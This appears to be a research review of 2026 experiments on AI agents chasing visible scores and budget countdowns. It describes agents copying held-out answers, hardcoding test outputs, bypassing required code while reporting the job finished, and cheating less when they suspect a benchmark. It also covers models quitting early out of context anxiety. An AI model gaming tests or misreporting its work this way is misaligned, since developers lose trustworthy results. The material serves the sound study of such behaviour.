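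In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents from six frontier models that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third of them cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Vaid also isolated the effect of a displayed verdict, which few experiments do, by showing agents a teammate's cheat and changing only its label. Nearly all of them copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and most copied one labelled as rejected. The verdict made a difference, but seeing the method seems to have mattered more. Similarly, the competing students in Florida showed a clear change in behaviour only when they saw both scores and methods.

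Low cheating rates may also depend on whether a model recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick, tentative experiment with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. On peralice's wider set of tasks, the cheating rate was about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5, although Gray Swan had found the two models tied.

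This complicates any future experiment on running scores. A line such as "31 of 40 tests pass, 36 needed" could make a task look more like a benchmark, and a model that behaves better when it thinks someone is measuring its conduct might cheat less for that reason alone.

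## Experiments in which agents chase a visible score

On a long task, a visible score can influence an agent many times, because the agent can check it, change something and check it again. Several experiments from 2026 study this loop. The researchers show the agent a score as it works, then evaluate the finished work on data or tests the agent never saw. They often use the gap between the visible and hidden results to measure how far the agent has raised its score without improving its work.

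### A user who keeps asking for more

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, imitated a user who supervises an agent only by its score. They began with a small task: predicting from census data whether a person has a high income. The agent had data on 600 people to learn from and on 200 more for the visible evaluation, and the file for those 200 included the correct answers. Data on another 200 people stayed hidden. After each round, the user reported the visible accuracy, gave a target of 95% and asked for a better result.

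GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 made five runs each. All ten runs reached 100% accuracy on the visible data, while accuracy on the hidden data stayed near 81%. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote an ordinary predictive model, then added a shortcut that copied the answers if the file had a column of them and used the model otherwise. The shortcut didn't improve accuracy on the hidden data because the answers there were missing.

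An accuracy of 81% means 162 correct answers out of 200, and the target of 95% means 190. For a model this accurate, chance typically moves the score by about

√(0.81 × 0.19 / 200) ≈ 2.8 points

from one sample of 200 people to another. The target was 14 points away, or five times as far. Unless a much better model was possible, no honest agent could have reached it, so this task was close to the impossible ones in *ImpossibleBench*.

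However, the score and the target don't explain all of the shortcut use. GPT-5.4 first used the shortcut in round 1.4 on average across five runs, so in at least three of them it must have done so in round 1, before the user had reported any score or mentioned the target. Claude Opus 4.6 first used it in round 3.6 on average.

Chen and colleagues then built AgentPressureBench from 34 machine learning tasks, most of them Kaggle contests, on subjects such as house prices, essay grades and dog breeds. They gave each task to 13 models three times, for 1,326 runs of up to 30 rounds. A simulated user reported the visible score after every round and asked for a higher one. The evaluation file again contained the answers, and the models were told this in the instructions.

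In 403 runs, or 30%, the agent used those answers as a shortcut at least once. This happened on every task and with every model except Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5.4 did it in 97% of its runs, and the five Claude models in 27% of theirs. GPT models mostly copied the answers into their submissions, while Claude models more often trained on them. GPT-5.4 also judged what counted as a shortcut. It agreed with human judges in 197 of 214 cases, and most of its errors were shortcuts it missed, so 403 may be too low.

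More capable models exploited the answers more often. Chen and colleagues compared each model's best hidden score with how often it took the shortcut. The rank correlation was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after thirty, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But 13 models from four families is a small sample. The Llama models and DeepSeek R1, which rarely took the shortcut, were also the oldest, and developers may have trained the newer models differently.

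The agents could not declare the job finished. A run ended only with a perfect visible score or after round 30, so an agent that had run out of honest improvements would still be asked for more.

### How the user asks, and what the rules say

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the user's tone by running four models on three of the tasks with four styles of message, all of which reported the score. The last column of the table ranks performance on the hidden data from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

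| Tone | Typical message | Took the shortcut by round 5 | Average round of first shortcut | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | "Please try another clean improvement" | 3 of 12 runs | 19.67 | 0.92 |
| Firm | "Better, but keep going" | 7 of 12 | 8.17 | 0.44 |
| Demanding | "This still is not enough!!!" | 9 of 12 | 4.08 | 0.33 |
| Abusive | Swearing and insults | 5 of 12 | 12.17 | 0.31 |

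Agents took the shortcut 15.6 rounds earlier under the demanding tone than under the mild one. The abusive tone partly reversed this trend, but with 12 runs per tone, the reversal may be due to chance. If tone made no difference, a gap as large as 3 of 12 runs against 9 of 12 would still occur about 4% of the time, and one as large as 5 of 12 against 9 of 12 about 20% of the time.

Hidden performance was best under the mild tone. This may be partly because an agent that copied the answers got a perfect score, which ended the run and any real progress. Early stopping can't be the whole explanation, because hidden performance was worst under abuse, even though agents copied the answers later. Chen and colleagues suggest that hostile messages make models work less well.

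Every agent saw its score, so this comparison isolates the effect of tone, not the effect of displaying the score. It does show that agents with the same display can behave very differently.

Rules made a larger difference than tone. Under the demanding tone and the standard instructions, all 12 runs eventually took the shortcut. Adding an instruction to treat the answers as part of a held-out test reduced this to 9 of 12, and explicitly banning their use for training, tuning or prediction reduced it to 1 of 12.

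The standard instructions had mentioned the answers without putting them off limits, so in some of the 403 runs the agents may have misunderstood what the user allowed. Other runs are harder to excuse, such as one with the held-out wording in which Claude Opus 4.6 noted that it shouldn't train on the answers and then copied them straight into its submission.

### What the gap measures

An agent that copies every answer scores 100% on the visible data, so the gap between its visible and hidden scores depends entirely on how well the rest of its program does on the hidden data. In the census task, the gap was 19 points. On a task about writing out Russian text as it is spoken, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied the answers and scored 100% on the visible data and 97% on the hidden data, a gap of 3 points. On a task about locating characters in old Japanese documents, Claude Opus 4.6 also copied the answers,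 and it scored 100% on the visible data and 0% on the hidden data. All of these agents cheated in the same way, so a small gap is weak evidence of honesty when the task is easy.

A large gap is also weak evidence of cheating. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agents could run visible tests that mostly checked one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combined features. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests covered joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and a hidden test could require all three in one query. The written specification called for such combinations, and the reference solution passed both sets of tests.

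Most agents came close to a full score on the visible tests, but their hidden results varied widely. Zhao and colleagues looked at the 90th percentile of the gap, meaning the size that only one run in ten exceeded. It grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. Between the smallest task and the largest, that comes to

27 × log₁₀(110,000 / 1,500) ≈ 50 points.

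The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Program length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation, though, and it doesn't measure how often an agent saw its score.

The most blatant case involved a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software around the agent picked the lookup table because it had the higher visible score. The software would have made the same choice between the two even if the agent had never seen a score.

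Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the difference a "reward hacking gap" but accept that the agent wasn't deliberately cheating. It seems more accurate to say that the work was unfinished and the visible tests could not detect this.

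SpecBench also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had developed under human supervision with a different set of tests. Nobody had tuned the compiler to SpecBench's visible score, yet it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid programs, because the tests used to develop it had covered only valid ones.

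This may explain why the two benchmarks seem to disagree about capable models. Stronger models took more shortcuts in AgentPressureBench, where researchers looked for shortcuts in the code. In SpecBench, weaker models had larger gaps, probably because they were worse at designing a large program whose parts fit together.

When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests of combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler. More steps didn't reliably help either. In an earlier study by the same team, agents tried to speed up programs for graphics chips. The share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26 points after 10 steps and by 58 points after 100. Extra steps gave the agents more looks at the score but also more time to find shortcuts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the display.

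### Shortcuts that agents could ignore

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, put the shortcuts into the data itself. Suppose each record comes from one of several devices, and the agent has to predict a value that follows the rule

value = part that depends on the measurements + fixed offset for the device + noise.

The measurements carry no information about each device's offset, but the agent can estimate it from the device's earlier values because the same devices appear in the training data and the visible test data. This doesn't work for the hidden data, which come from new devices.

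In a second task, the training data contained near-copies of the visible test cases. In a third, the data and answers were random, so no legitimate method would score above 50% on average. The researchers gave these tasks to seven agents, which could score their work any number of times before time ran out.

Two AI judges classified 60.2% of the runs with default instructions as reward hacking. Adding a rule that warned against such shortcuts reduced this share only to 54.0%. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. In the classification task, the median gap between visible and hidden accuracy was 25 points for runs judged as reward hacking and half a point for the rest.

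It is debatable whether estimating a device's offset is cheating. Someone who expects to see the same devices again should do it, and the default instructions didn't say that the hidden data would come from new ones. The judges found the most reward hacking on this task (82.5%) and the least on the random one (16.3%), where an agent had to fit the visible answers directly to gain an advantage. The result with the added rule is more informative, because that rule explicitly warned against this kind of overlap.

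Six of the seven agents showed that they had noticed the shortcut in 88% to 100% of the runs that both judges called reward hacking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned whether the shortcut was valid in about a third of its cases but submitted the result anyway.

Asking agents to reflect on their work didn't reliably reduce reward hacking. Prasad and colleagues told some agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it, and 40 of 71 runs (56%) involved reward hacking, compared with 35 of 63 (56%) without this request. In the earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, a self-review after each improvement in the score reduced reward hacking from 79% to 59% on the graphics-chip tasks but raised it from 44% to 65% on a set of optimisation problems.

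The rule in AgentPressureBench may have worked better because it named the specific act of using the answers in the file, while the BaitBench rule listed kinds of shortcut and left agents to recognise them in the data. *CheatBench* (2026) tested newer agents with short reminders such as "Don't cheat!" and found that these could substantially reduce cheating but did not reliably prevent it. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 cheated most, at 77.9%. The rate for GPT-6 Sol was 71.9%, whereas Gray Swan found a rate of 1.1% for the later GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI may have improved the model a great deal, or the two tests may measure different things.

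*CheatBench* also varied how demanding a goal the prompt set in a chess task. Agents cheated far less when asked to show their ability against other players than when asked to beat the best chess algorithms.

AgentPressureBench and BaitBench both left the answers where the agent could access them and kept the agent working. BaitBench gave the agent a timer and instructions never to stop. SpecBench had no demanding user, but its agents could read the tests. None of the three compared an agent that saw its score with one that didn't, so we can't tell from them how much of the damage came from showing the score.

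### Taking the score away

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) came closer to that comparison. Agents were given an interactive data table built in one web framework and had to rebuild it as a reusable library for another. The researchers had 222 tests of how the table should behave. Some agents never saw the tests. Others could run them at any time and see by name which ones passed, but couldn't read the test code. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each made three runs without the tests and six with them.

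The tests operated a demonstration page as a user would, and the page was supposed to use the library. An agent could instead write the behaviour directly into the page and leave the library unused or unwritten. Ma and colleagues checked four parts of each library for this. They read the code, then disabled library functions that looked unused and confirmed that the tests still passed.

| | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs that bypassed part of the library |
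|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, no access to tests | 165 to 189 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, access to tests | 222 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.5, no access to tests | 148 to 173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5, access to tests | 161 to 222 | 5 of 6 |

Without access to the tests, both agents wrote real but incomplete libraries. With access, nearly every run scored 221 or 222, but seven of the 12 runs bypassed at least part of the library. In one, GPT-5.5 wrote no library, put everything into a single file of 1,758 lines, and reported that it had finished the job. Only one GPT-5.5 run with access bypassed no part of the library. The agent never used the tests in that run, and it scored 161, about the same as the runs without access.

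For Claude, access to the tests did more good than harm. In three of its runs, the instructions called the tests a development aid and not the goal, and each time Claude produced a working library that passed every test. Without access, it passed an average of 177. Both of its bypasses came under looser instructions. However, Claude wrote its own tests and packaged the library for reuse only when it had no access.

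This is the closest of these experiments to a comparison with and without a score, but it changes several things at once. Agents with access learned which behaviours failed as well as how many, and their instructions differed in other ways. The tests also required a demonstration page, which none of the agents without access had built, so they had no page in which to bypass the library. Ma and colleagues reply that nobody can test such a library without a page that uses it, which is fair, but the zeros in the table are still partly a result of the design. Ma and colleagues suggest a follow-up in which the agent sees only the number of passes, which would be much closer to a test of the running score.

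The experiment by Bertran and colleagues remains the best evidence on agents that see a score but can't read the answers, and those agents didn't overfit. In separate runs, agents had the validation data and were pressed to score well. Their visible result was more than 10% better than the hidden one at 38 of 102 points of progress. A fresh agent with a 128-token description of the method, but no validation data, reproduced none of those 38 inflated results and failed on 6 of the other 64. Reproducing work this way could help a company spot an inflated score.

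Part of the effect of a score may come from what the agent thinks a pass is worth. Vaid used programming problems with a faulty test that only a forbidden cheat could pass. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a group without that sentence. The comparison group also had team instructions, so the sentence was not the only difference, but agents working alone without it cheated at a similarly low rate (7%) in another of Vaid's experiments. Agents can't learn from the sentence how well their work is going, so the comparison tests something closer to the effect of a pass mark than that of a running score.

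The content of the feedback matters too. In the first of two studies in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), the failure reports included the expected answers, and Codex wrote code that depended on them. For the second study, the researchers removed the answers from the reports and tested the results on hidden data. They had predicted that Codex's solution would not work on new data, but its core algorithm generalized better than any other. They recommend that failure reports show the input and the program's output but not the correct answer. For the bank company, that would mean reporting "got 3 April" without "expected 4 March", so the agent has to work out the right date from the bank statement.

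## Showing the time or budget left

A countdown can affect when an agent stops and what it tries first, even though it gives the agent no score to optimize. It shows how much time or budget is left, but to decide whether to continue, the agent also needs to know how much the remaining work will take.

Suppose the bank company's agent has 31 tests passing, needs 36, and has 180,000 tokens left. Whether it should carry on depends on how many tokens each additional test takes to pass, which the countdown doesn't show. At 30,000 tokens per test, the agent needs 150,000 and should carry on. At 50,000, it needs 250,000 and should save its work and report how far it got.

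### How a countdown reaches the model

With Anthropic's task budgets, a developer sets a total number of tokens for everything the model does in response to one user message. Anthropic's servers insert a marker into the conversation showing how many tokens remain, and update it as the model thinks, writes, calls tools and reads the results.

In Anthropic's example, a model has 100,000 tokens to check some code for security problems. It uses 5,000 on planning and its first command, which leaves 95,000. The command's output takes 2,800 and the next step 4,000, which leaves 88,200. After another 1,200 tokens of output and a 6,000-token report, it finishes with 81,000 left. The harness resends the whole history at each step, but the countdown subtracts each piece of text only once.

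The budget is advisory. A model may overrun it when stopping partway through an action would do more damage than finishing it, so a developer who wants a firm limit has to set a separate cap on the length of each response. The countdown is meant to let the model finish in an orderly way and summarize what it found. A sudden cutoff could leave the bank program with half a function rewritten and every test failing. An agent that knows its budget is running out can go back to the last version that worked.

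The figure can be wrong. If the developer's own software replaces a long history with a summary, Anthropic's servers have no record of how much the agent had already used, so the count restarts from the full total unless the developer passes on the correct remainder. A new message from the user is supposed to start a fresh budget, but for now the countdown also subtracts earlier conversation that is still in the context window, so an agent on its second job may have more left than it sees.

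Anthropic advises developers to measure how many tokens their tasks use without a budget, then set the first budget near the top of that range. A much smaller budget would put the agent under pressure even if the company had plenty of tokens to spare.

### Does the display change what agents do?

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) is the cleanest test of a countdown by itself. Two copies of a model had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to agree on a job contract, including salary, bonus and start date. Each message used up as much time as it would take to say aloud. All pairs learned the deadline at the start, and the only difference between the two groups was that one also saw the time left on every turn, as in "137 seconds left".

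Pairs of GPT-5.1 agents reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations when told the deadline once, and in 97 when shown a countdown. Their offers were about equally good either way, but agents accepted 4.5% of them with the countdown and 0.6% without it.

The agents without a countdown were capable of negotiating. When Sehgal and colleagues replaced the deadline with a limit of five to nine turns, 98% to 100% of pairs reached a deal. An average message took about 37 seconds, so a 300-second deadline left room for about eight. The agents apparently didn't work this out, or didn't act on it.

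A countdown also keeps reminding an agent that it has a deadline, so Sehgal and colleagues tested a message that repeated the original deadline every turn without showing the time left.

| Negotiations that ended in a deal | Deadline stated once | Deadline repeated every turn | Time left shown every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 47% | 68% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% | 7% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 16% | 28% |

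The reminder accounts for little of the benefit. But GPT-5.1 made more deals with a different message than with the countdown. This message, shown on every turn, was that the deadline was approaching and the model should act with urgency. It contained no number and appeared even at the start, when the deadline was still minutes away. So a model can respond to pressure alone, and some of the countdown's effect may also come from pressure.

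Hurrying was the right response in these negotiations, because a decent offer was often available and the alternative was no deal. In other kinds of work it could lead to worse results. For example, an agent that hurries to finish a program might stop with nine tests failing.

The effect also varied a lot between models. Sehgal and colleagues compared ten models and settings, and the countdown made a statistically clear difference in five. One small model, Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off, closed about 31% of deals with or without the countdown. Several others closed almost none, so their results say little about the countdown's effect. Telling agents to estimate the time themselves worked better than the countdown for GPT-5.1, less well for GPT-4.1, and not at all for GPT-5 mini.

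### Spending more, spending less, or ignoring the number

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a countdown of tool calls on agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. Each agent could run up to 100 searches and open up to 100 pages. For some agents, the harness followed every result with a note showing how many calls of each kind they had used and had left.

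Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets. Several of these gains are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce gains in all nine. Liu and colleagues also tried smaller limits with Gemini 2.5 Pro on one of the question sets.

| Limit on each tool | Countdown | Accuracy | Searches used | Cost per question |
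|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the agent with a countdown and a limit of 10 did as well as the agent with a limit of 100 and cost 31% less. But when the limit was 10 both with and without the countdown, the countdown raised the cost by 31%. It seems to have led the agent to use more of a small budget, and to use it better, rather than to spend less.

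The agent without a countdown used only 14 of its 100 searches. Liu and colleagues explain that such agents stop because they think they have a good enough answer or are stuck, without knowing how much of their budget is left. A countdown might therefore keep some agents from giving up by showing them that they have barely used their budget.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the countdown. The agent also received advice on how to use the tools at different levels of remaining budget, and each note included an instruction to make the best use of the available resources.

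A similar display had no visible effect on coding agents, according to Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*. Ramp, which sells software for controlling company spending, gave agents 50,000 tokens to fix a bug and showed them a running count of tokens used and left, with a warning that exceeding the budget would mean failing the task. In more than 14,000 messages from several families of models, no agent referred to the budget. Ramp also saw no meaningful change in success rates, spending or the number of turns.

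Ramp then told the agents that their grade would fall as they spent more, and again saw no change. It added a tool for requesting a larger budget, which the agents never used in more than 5,000 turns.

Ramp has a commercial interest in concluding that agents can't control their own spending, and it gives no figures for the success rates and costs it compared. An agent can also respond to a number without mentioning it. But if the display had a large effect, it would be odd for none of Ramp's measurements to change.

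The three results may differ because knowing the remaining budget was more useful to some agents than to others. A negotiator must decide every turn whether to accept an offer or hold out, and that choice depends directly on the time left. A searcher has to decide whether to look further. An agent fixing a bug has to find the bug whatever its budget, so it has fewer ways to use the number. Liu and colleagues also gave their agents advice on what to do at each stage, whereas Ramp's agents got a number and a threat. Similarly, in the experiments on impossible tasks, cheating fell most when the instructions told agents what to do about a bad test.

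### Judging when more spending is worthwhile

Ramp then required coding agents that had used up their 50,000 tokens to approve or refuse their own extensions. Agents approved 97% of the time when approval was the default, and 79% when the prompt presented both choices neutrally.

That is poor control of spending, but it is what one should expect from an agent that aims to pass. Refusing ended the job unfinished and earned the agent nothing. Agents also tend to judge their own work kindly, so Ramp gave the decision to a separate model, the controller, which saw a summary of the work so far. The scoring rule was simple:

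| Controller's decision | Agent would succeed | Agent would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approve more spending | 1 | 0 |
| Refuse | ½ | ½ |

If the agent's chance of success is p, approving is worth p on average, so the controller should approve whenever p is above one half. Ramp tested six models on 100 cases, half of which would have succeeded with more budget. The models got between 49% and 67% of the cases right, compared with 50% for a coin flip, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did clearly better than chance. GPT-5.4 approved 58% of the runs that would have succeeded and 60% of those that would have failed.

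When Ramp told the controllers the chance of success for each task, all six made the right decision every time. They could do the arithmetic, but they couldn't estimate that chance by looking at the work. They were also easily swayed by advice. GPT-5.4 Mini was right 98% of the time when a "colleague" gave it correct advice and 6% of the time when the advice was wrong. So a company that uses a controller should probably not let it read the working agent's account of its progress.

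In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the same kind of judgment in five models on four kinds of task, including coding, web search and running a simulated warehouse. They let each agent work without a budget and recorded what it did. Then they replayed the recording, paused after each turn, and asked the same model how large a budget it would need to finish from there. The model could give a range or say the task was impossible.

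Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at this, with a correlation of about 0.35. This could easily be chance, since there were at most 20 pairs of model and task. A company can't assume that a more capable agent will also predict the cost of its work accurately.

In all 20 pairs, models more often underestimated than overestimated how much more budget they would need. On runs that went on to fail, they still predicted that success was possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when little of the budget was left to save.

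Late warnings were still useful. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the harness had stopped each run the first time the model called the task impossible.

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped early | False alarms during successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
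| Qwen3 235B | 39% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

The last column gives the share of estimates, not of runs. Stopping early would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points.

Suppose a company runs 100 tasks at 500,000 tokens each, and 30 of them fail. Saving half the tokens spent on the failures would free 7.5 million, enough for 15 more tasks. At the same success rate, 10 or 11 of those would succeed, while perhaps three successes would be lost to false alarms. The trade is worthwhile if the company has other work waiting, unless it needs the three tasks it lost.

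None of the working agents in this study saw a budget, so the results show what a model can estimate partway through a job but not how a countdown would affect the model. They suggest that a harness can get some of the benefit by occasionally prompting the agent for an estimate and controlling when the agent stops.

### Training agents to use a countdown

Ramp suspects that its agents ignored the display because nobody had trained them to be frugal. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for this. The experiments used two small models, Qwen3.5 with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, mostly on tasks that involve writing code to operate simulated apps. Every agent saw its total and remaining budget on every turn.

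Before training, showing the agents their remaining budget helped little. With a budget of 36 steps, the larger model completed 37% of tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%. When the budget was in tokens, the larger model stayed within it less than half the time. Training that rewarded only success helped somewhat, but the agents still often went over budget. Training that also penalized going over budget worked much better, and the benefit carried over to budgets and tasks not used in training.

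Agents trained to respect the budget learned to make more app requests per step when they had fewer steps. They made about 1.9 requests per step with ten steps available, and about 1.5 or 1.6 with 32. Agents trained only to succeed made about one request per step whatever the budget.

How a developer punishes overspending makes a difference. Suppose an agent is near its limit and has probability p of succeeding in time, but will otherwise overspend. It could also stop now and fail within budget, for a reward of 0. If overspending also earns 0, carrying on is worth p, so the agent should always try. If overspending earns −1, carrying on is worth

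p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

so the agent should stop whenever its chance is below one half.

Lamb and colleagues tried both rules. Agents trained under the harsher one generally kept to their budgets most reliably, but their rate of success within budget averaged 6.0 points below the best method's, compared with 3.3 points under the milder rule. They suggest that the penalty made agents hesitant near the limit. Punishing overspending too severely may therefore train an agent to give up.

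All of these agents had the countdown, so the comparison measures the effect of the training, not of the display. It may also help explain why Anthropic offers task budgets on only some of its models, although Anthropic doesn't give a reason.

### Stopping because of a mistaken belief

Whether stopping early is a failure depends on what is really left. An agent can be right or wrong about it in two ways.

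| | Agent thinks it has enough budget to finish | Agent thinks it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It has enough | Carries on and may finish | Gives up on work it could have completed |
| It doesn't | Works until the harness cuts it off | Saves its work and reports, which is justified |

Context anxiety, when a model wraps up early because it wrongly thinks its context window is nearly full, belongs in the top right.

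*‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025), a news report, describes what Cognition found in September 2025 when it rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had designed that model to keep track of its available tokens. As the model approached its estimated limit, it summarised its work, made quicker decisions, and sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished. Its estimates of how many tokens it had left were very precise but consistently too low.

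Cognition responded by enabling a version of the model with a million-token context window but using no more than 200,000 tokens of it. The model then behaved normally. Its usable context was no larger than before, so its belief about the limit seems to have caused the shortcuts. This was a product fix, not a controlled experiment, but it comes close to isolating the effect of that belief. One drawback is that an agent that expects a million tokens has no reason to prepare for the end at 200,000.

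Anthropic saw the same behaviour in its own harness for building applications. Summarising the history, as Codex does, wasn't enough for Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic instead used context resets, which clear the context window and start a fresh agent with a written handover from the previous one.

A reset takes extra time and tokens, and the new agent has only the information in the handover note. If the note records that 31 tests pass but omits three failed attempts at the date problem, the new agent may repeat them. Anthropic dropped the resets when it moved to Claude Opus 4.5, which largely no longer showed context anxiety. The problem may therefore be a fault of particular models, and developers should check whether their current model still has it before building a harness to compensate for it.

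In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) looked for a wider version of the problem. They gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and twelve need 4,095. The models saw no countdown. Other models then checked each attempt for statements that the task was too long or exceeded the model's capacity.

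| Model | Share of failures that involved giving up |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% |
| o4 Mini | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% |

Attempts with context anxiety were 15.3 percentage points less likely to succeed than others by the same model on puzzles of the same size. Those that did succeed had answers 54% longer. Igbinedion and colleagues also asked the models afterwards how many tokens they had used. Models overestimated by 24% when they had shown anxiety and underestimated by 19% when they had not. The underestimate fits the optimism that Lin and colleagues found.

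Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that overestimating the cost of a task leads a model to give up. That is plausible, but they collected the estimates after each attempt, so the model may have given up first and overestimated the cost afterward. Concern about the cost was also sometimes reasonable. If each move takes ten tokens, writing out 4,095 moves takes about 41,000 tokens before any reasoning, and Igbinedion and colleagues put the typical limit at 60,000 to 128,000.

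Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that caused Cognition trouble, rarely gave up on these puzzles, so Cognition and the puzzle study may have found different problems. Cognition's model underestimated how much it had left near the end of long jobs, while the puzzle study is mostly about models that overestimated how much a single answer would take. An accurate countdown could correct a model's estimate of what it has left, but not its estimate of what an answer will take.

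Igbinedion and colleagues also trained a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions that contained no statements about running out of room. The training puzzles had even numbers of disks, and the model was tested on odd numbers. With five disks, context anxiety fell from 28% to 12% and the model solved 25 of 30 puzzles, up from 23. With seven disks, context anxiety fell from 63% to 34%, but the model solved only 2 of 30, up from 1. Most of its earlier refusals on the larger puzzle were probably justified, since it rarely solved the puzzle when it tried. Training an agent never to stop would only make it use more tokens on such tasks.

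A long context can also make an agent stop early, even if the agent doesn't believe it is near a limit. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that search agents based on four open models gave premature, uncertain answers as their contexts grew. If an agent stops early because a long history has made its work worse, a countdown won't help, but a fresh context might.

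### Cheating as the budget runs out

None of these studies measured whether a countdown makes agents cheat. Cognition's report that Sonnet 4.5 cut corners comes closest, but it seems to describe rushed work rather than faked results. In BaitBench, agents worked against a timer and cheated often, but none worked without a timer for comparison.

There are reasons to expect a countdown to have some effect. Anthropic's researchers found that a pattern of activity inside a Claude model, which they associate with desperation, grows stronger when tokens run low. The earlier calculation about cheating also suggests that a countdown could matter most when the agent can see its score, because it can then work out whether honest work will fall short. A proper test would therefore split agents into four groups that see only the score, only the countdown, both or neither, and judge each group's work with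 an evaluation the agents can't see.

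## Whether repeated failure leads to cheating

An agent that can see its running score gets another score below the pass mark after each failed attempt. Zhong and colleagues suspected that failing at honest attempts makes a model more inclined to cheat. Measurements of models' internal activity partly support this idea, but records of when agents cheat support it less, because some agents cheat before they have failed at anything.

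### A pattern that grows with failure

As a model reads and writes, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic looked for patterns in these numbers that correspond to emotions. For each of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "brooding", it had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who feel that emotion. It then fed the stories back through the model, recorded the activations, and extracted a characteristic pattern for each emotion, called an emotion vector.

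Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model's activations are just two numbers, which average (5, 2) on stories about desperate characters and (1, 2) on other stories. The difference, (4, 0), is the "desperate" vector, so a high first number in a new text means that the vector is active there. Steering means adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model works. It lets researchers keep the prompt the same and test whether the vector affects behaviour.

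In one of Anthropic's examples, the model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly tight time limit. The "desperate" vector was weak during the first attempt and grew stronger after each failure. It peaked when the model considered a shortcut that worked only for lists like those in the tests, and it faded once the shortcut passed. The same vector also grows stronger when the model notices its tokens running low.

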